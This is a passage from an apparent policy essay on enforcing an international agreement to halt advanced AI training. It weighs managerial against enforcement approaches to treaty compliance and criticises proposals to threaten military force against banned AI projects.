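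The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that sanctions do little to make states keep treaties. In their view, most governments intend to comply but fall short because the rules are ambiguous, because they lack money or trained staff, or because changes at home take time. Sanctions also burden the states that impose them and often seem illegitimate. Their "managerial" school therefore recommends regular reporting, discussion and technical help, and expects states to care about staying in good standing.

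George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, from the "enforcement" school, replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway. The more a treaty requires a government to give up, the more the government can gain by cheating, and the stronger the enforcement has to be. An agreement to stop training more capable AI would require governments to give up a great deal, so compliance with undemanding treaties is weak evidence that persuasion would be enough.

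Research by Steven Hoffman and others, which Scholefield and colleagues cite, found that treaties were more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. The EU's experience partly supports the managerial school, since the specialised offices that candidates built may explain why they obeyed ordinary EU law so well after joining. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combined both approaches. When Russia could not stop making banned chemicals on time in the mid-1990s, other parties restricted its exports of them and helped pay to close the factories.

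An AI agency would need both as well. Technical help suits a member whose chip register is late because few of its officials understand chips. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose an agency that would license and audit AI developers directly in countries without a body qualified to do so. Such help would do little to stop a government that had decided to train a banned model.

Strict enforcement could also keep major states out. In 2011, Canada was far from meeting its climate target under the Kyoto Protocol and announced that it was leaving. The United States and China are absent even from the Paris Call, which has no penalties, so fear of punishment cannot be the only obstacle. But a government that already resists limits on AI has even less reason to accept enforceable ones.

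MIRI sketches a gradual approach in which the United States and China would begin with joint statements and notice of large training runs, then try out inspections, and only later accept binding limits. This seems more realistic than starting with the full agreement, but it could repeat the EU's mistake of leaving penalties until after states have joined, when each founder can veto them. The founders could avoid this by agreeing on the penalties at the start and delaying when they take effect.

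### The danger of threatening force

Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider attacking a project that threatened everyone's survival whether or not a treaty mentioned such attacks. They expect that openly stating the conditions for an attack would strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. Their draft requires attacks to be proportionate and to end once the threat is gone. Members would also promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

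That promise would be hard to keep for a country whose data centres had just been bombed. "Credible evidence" is a low standard for starting a war, and a government could use it as a pretext to damage a competitor. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one in any ordinary sense. Threats could also drive AI projects underground. After the strikes on Iran, inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium.

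Requiring a published technical finding before any attack would make mistaken or pretextual attacks less likely, but it would not make force much more useful. A strike on a nuclear-armed power could start a nuclear war, so the threat would be credible mainly against weaker states such as the importing state, which the agency could already cut off from chips.
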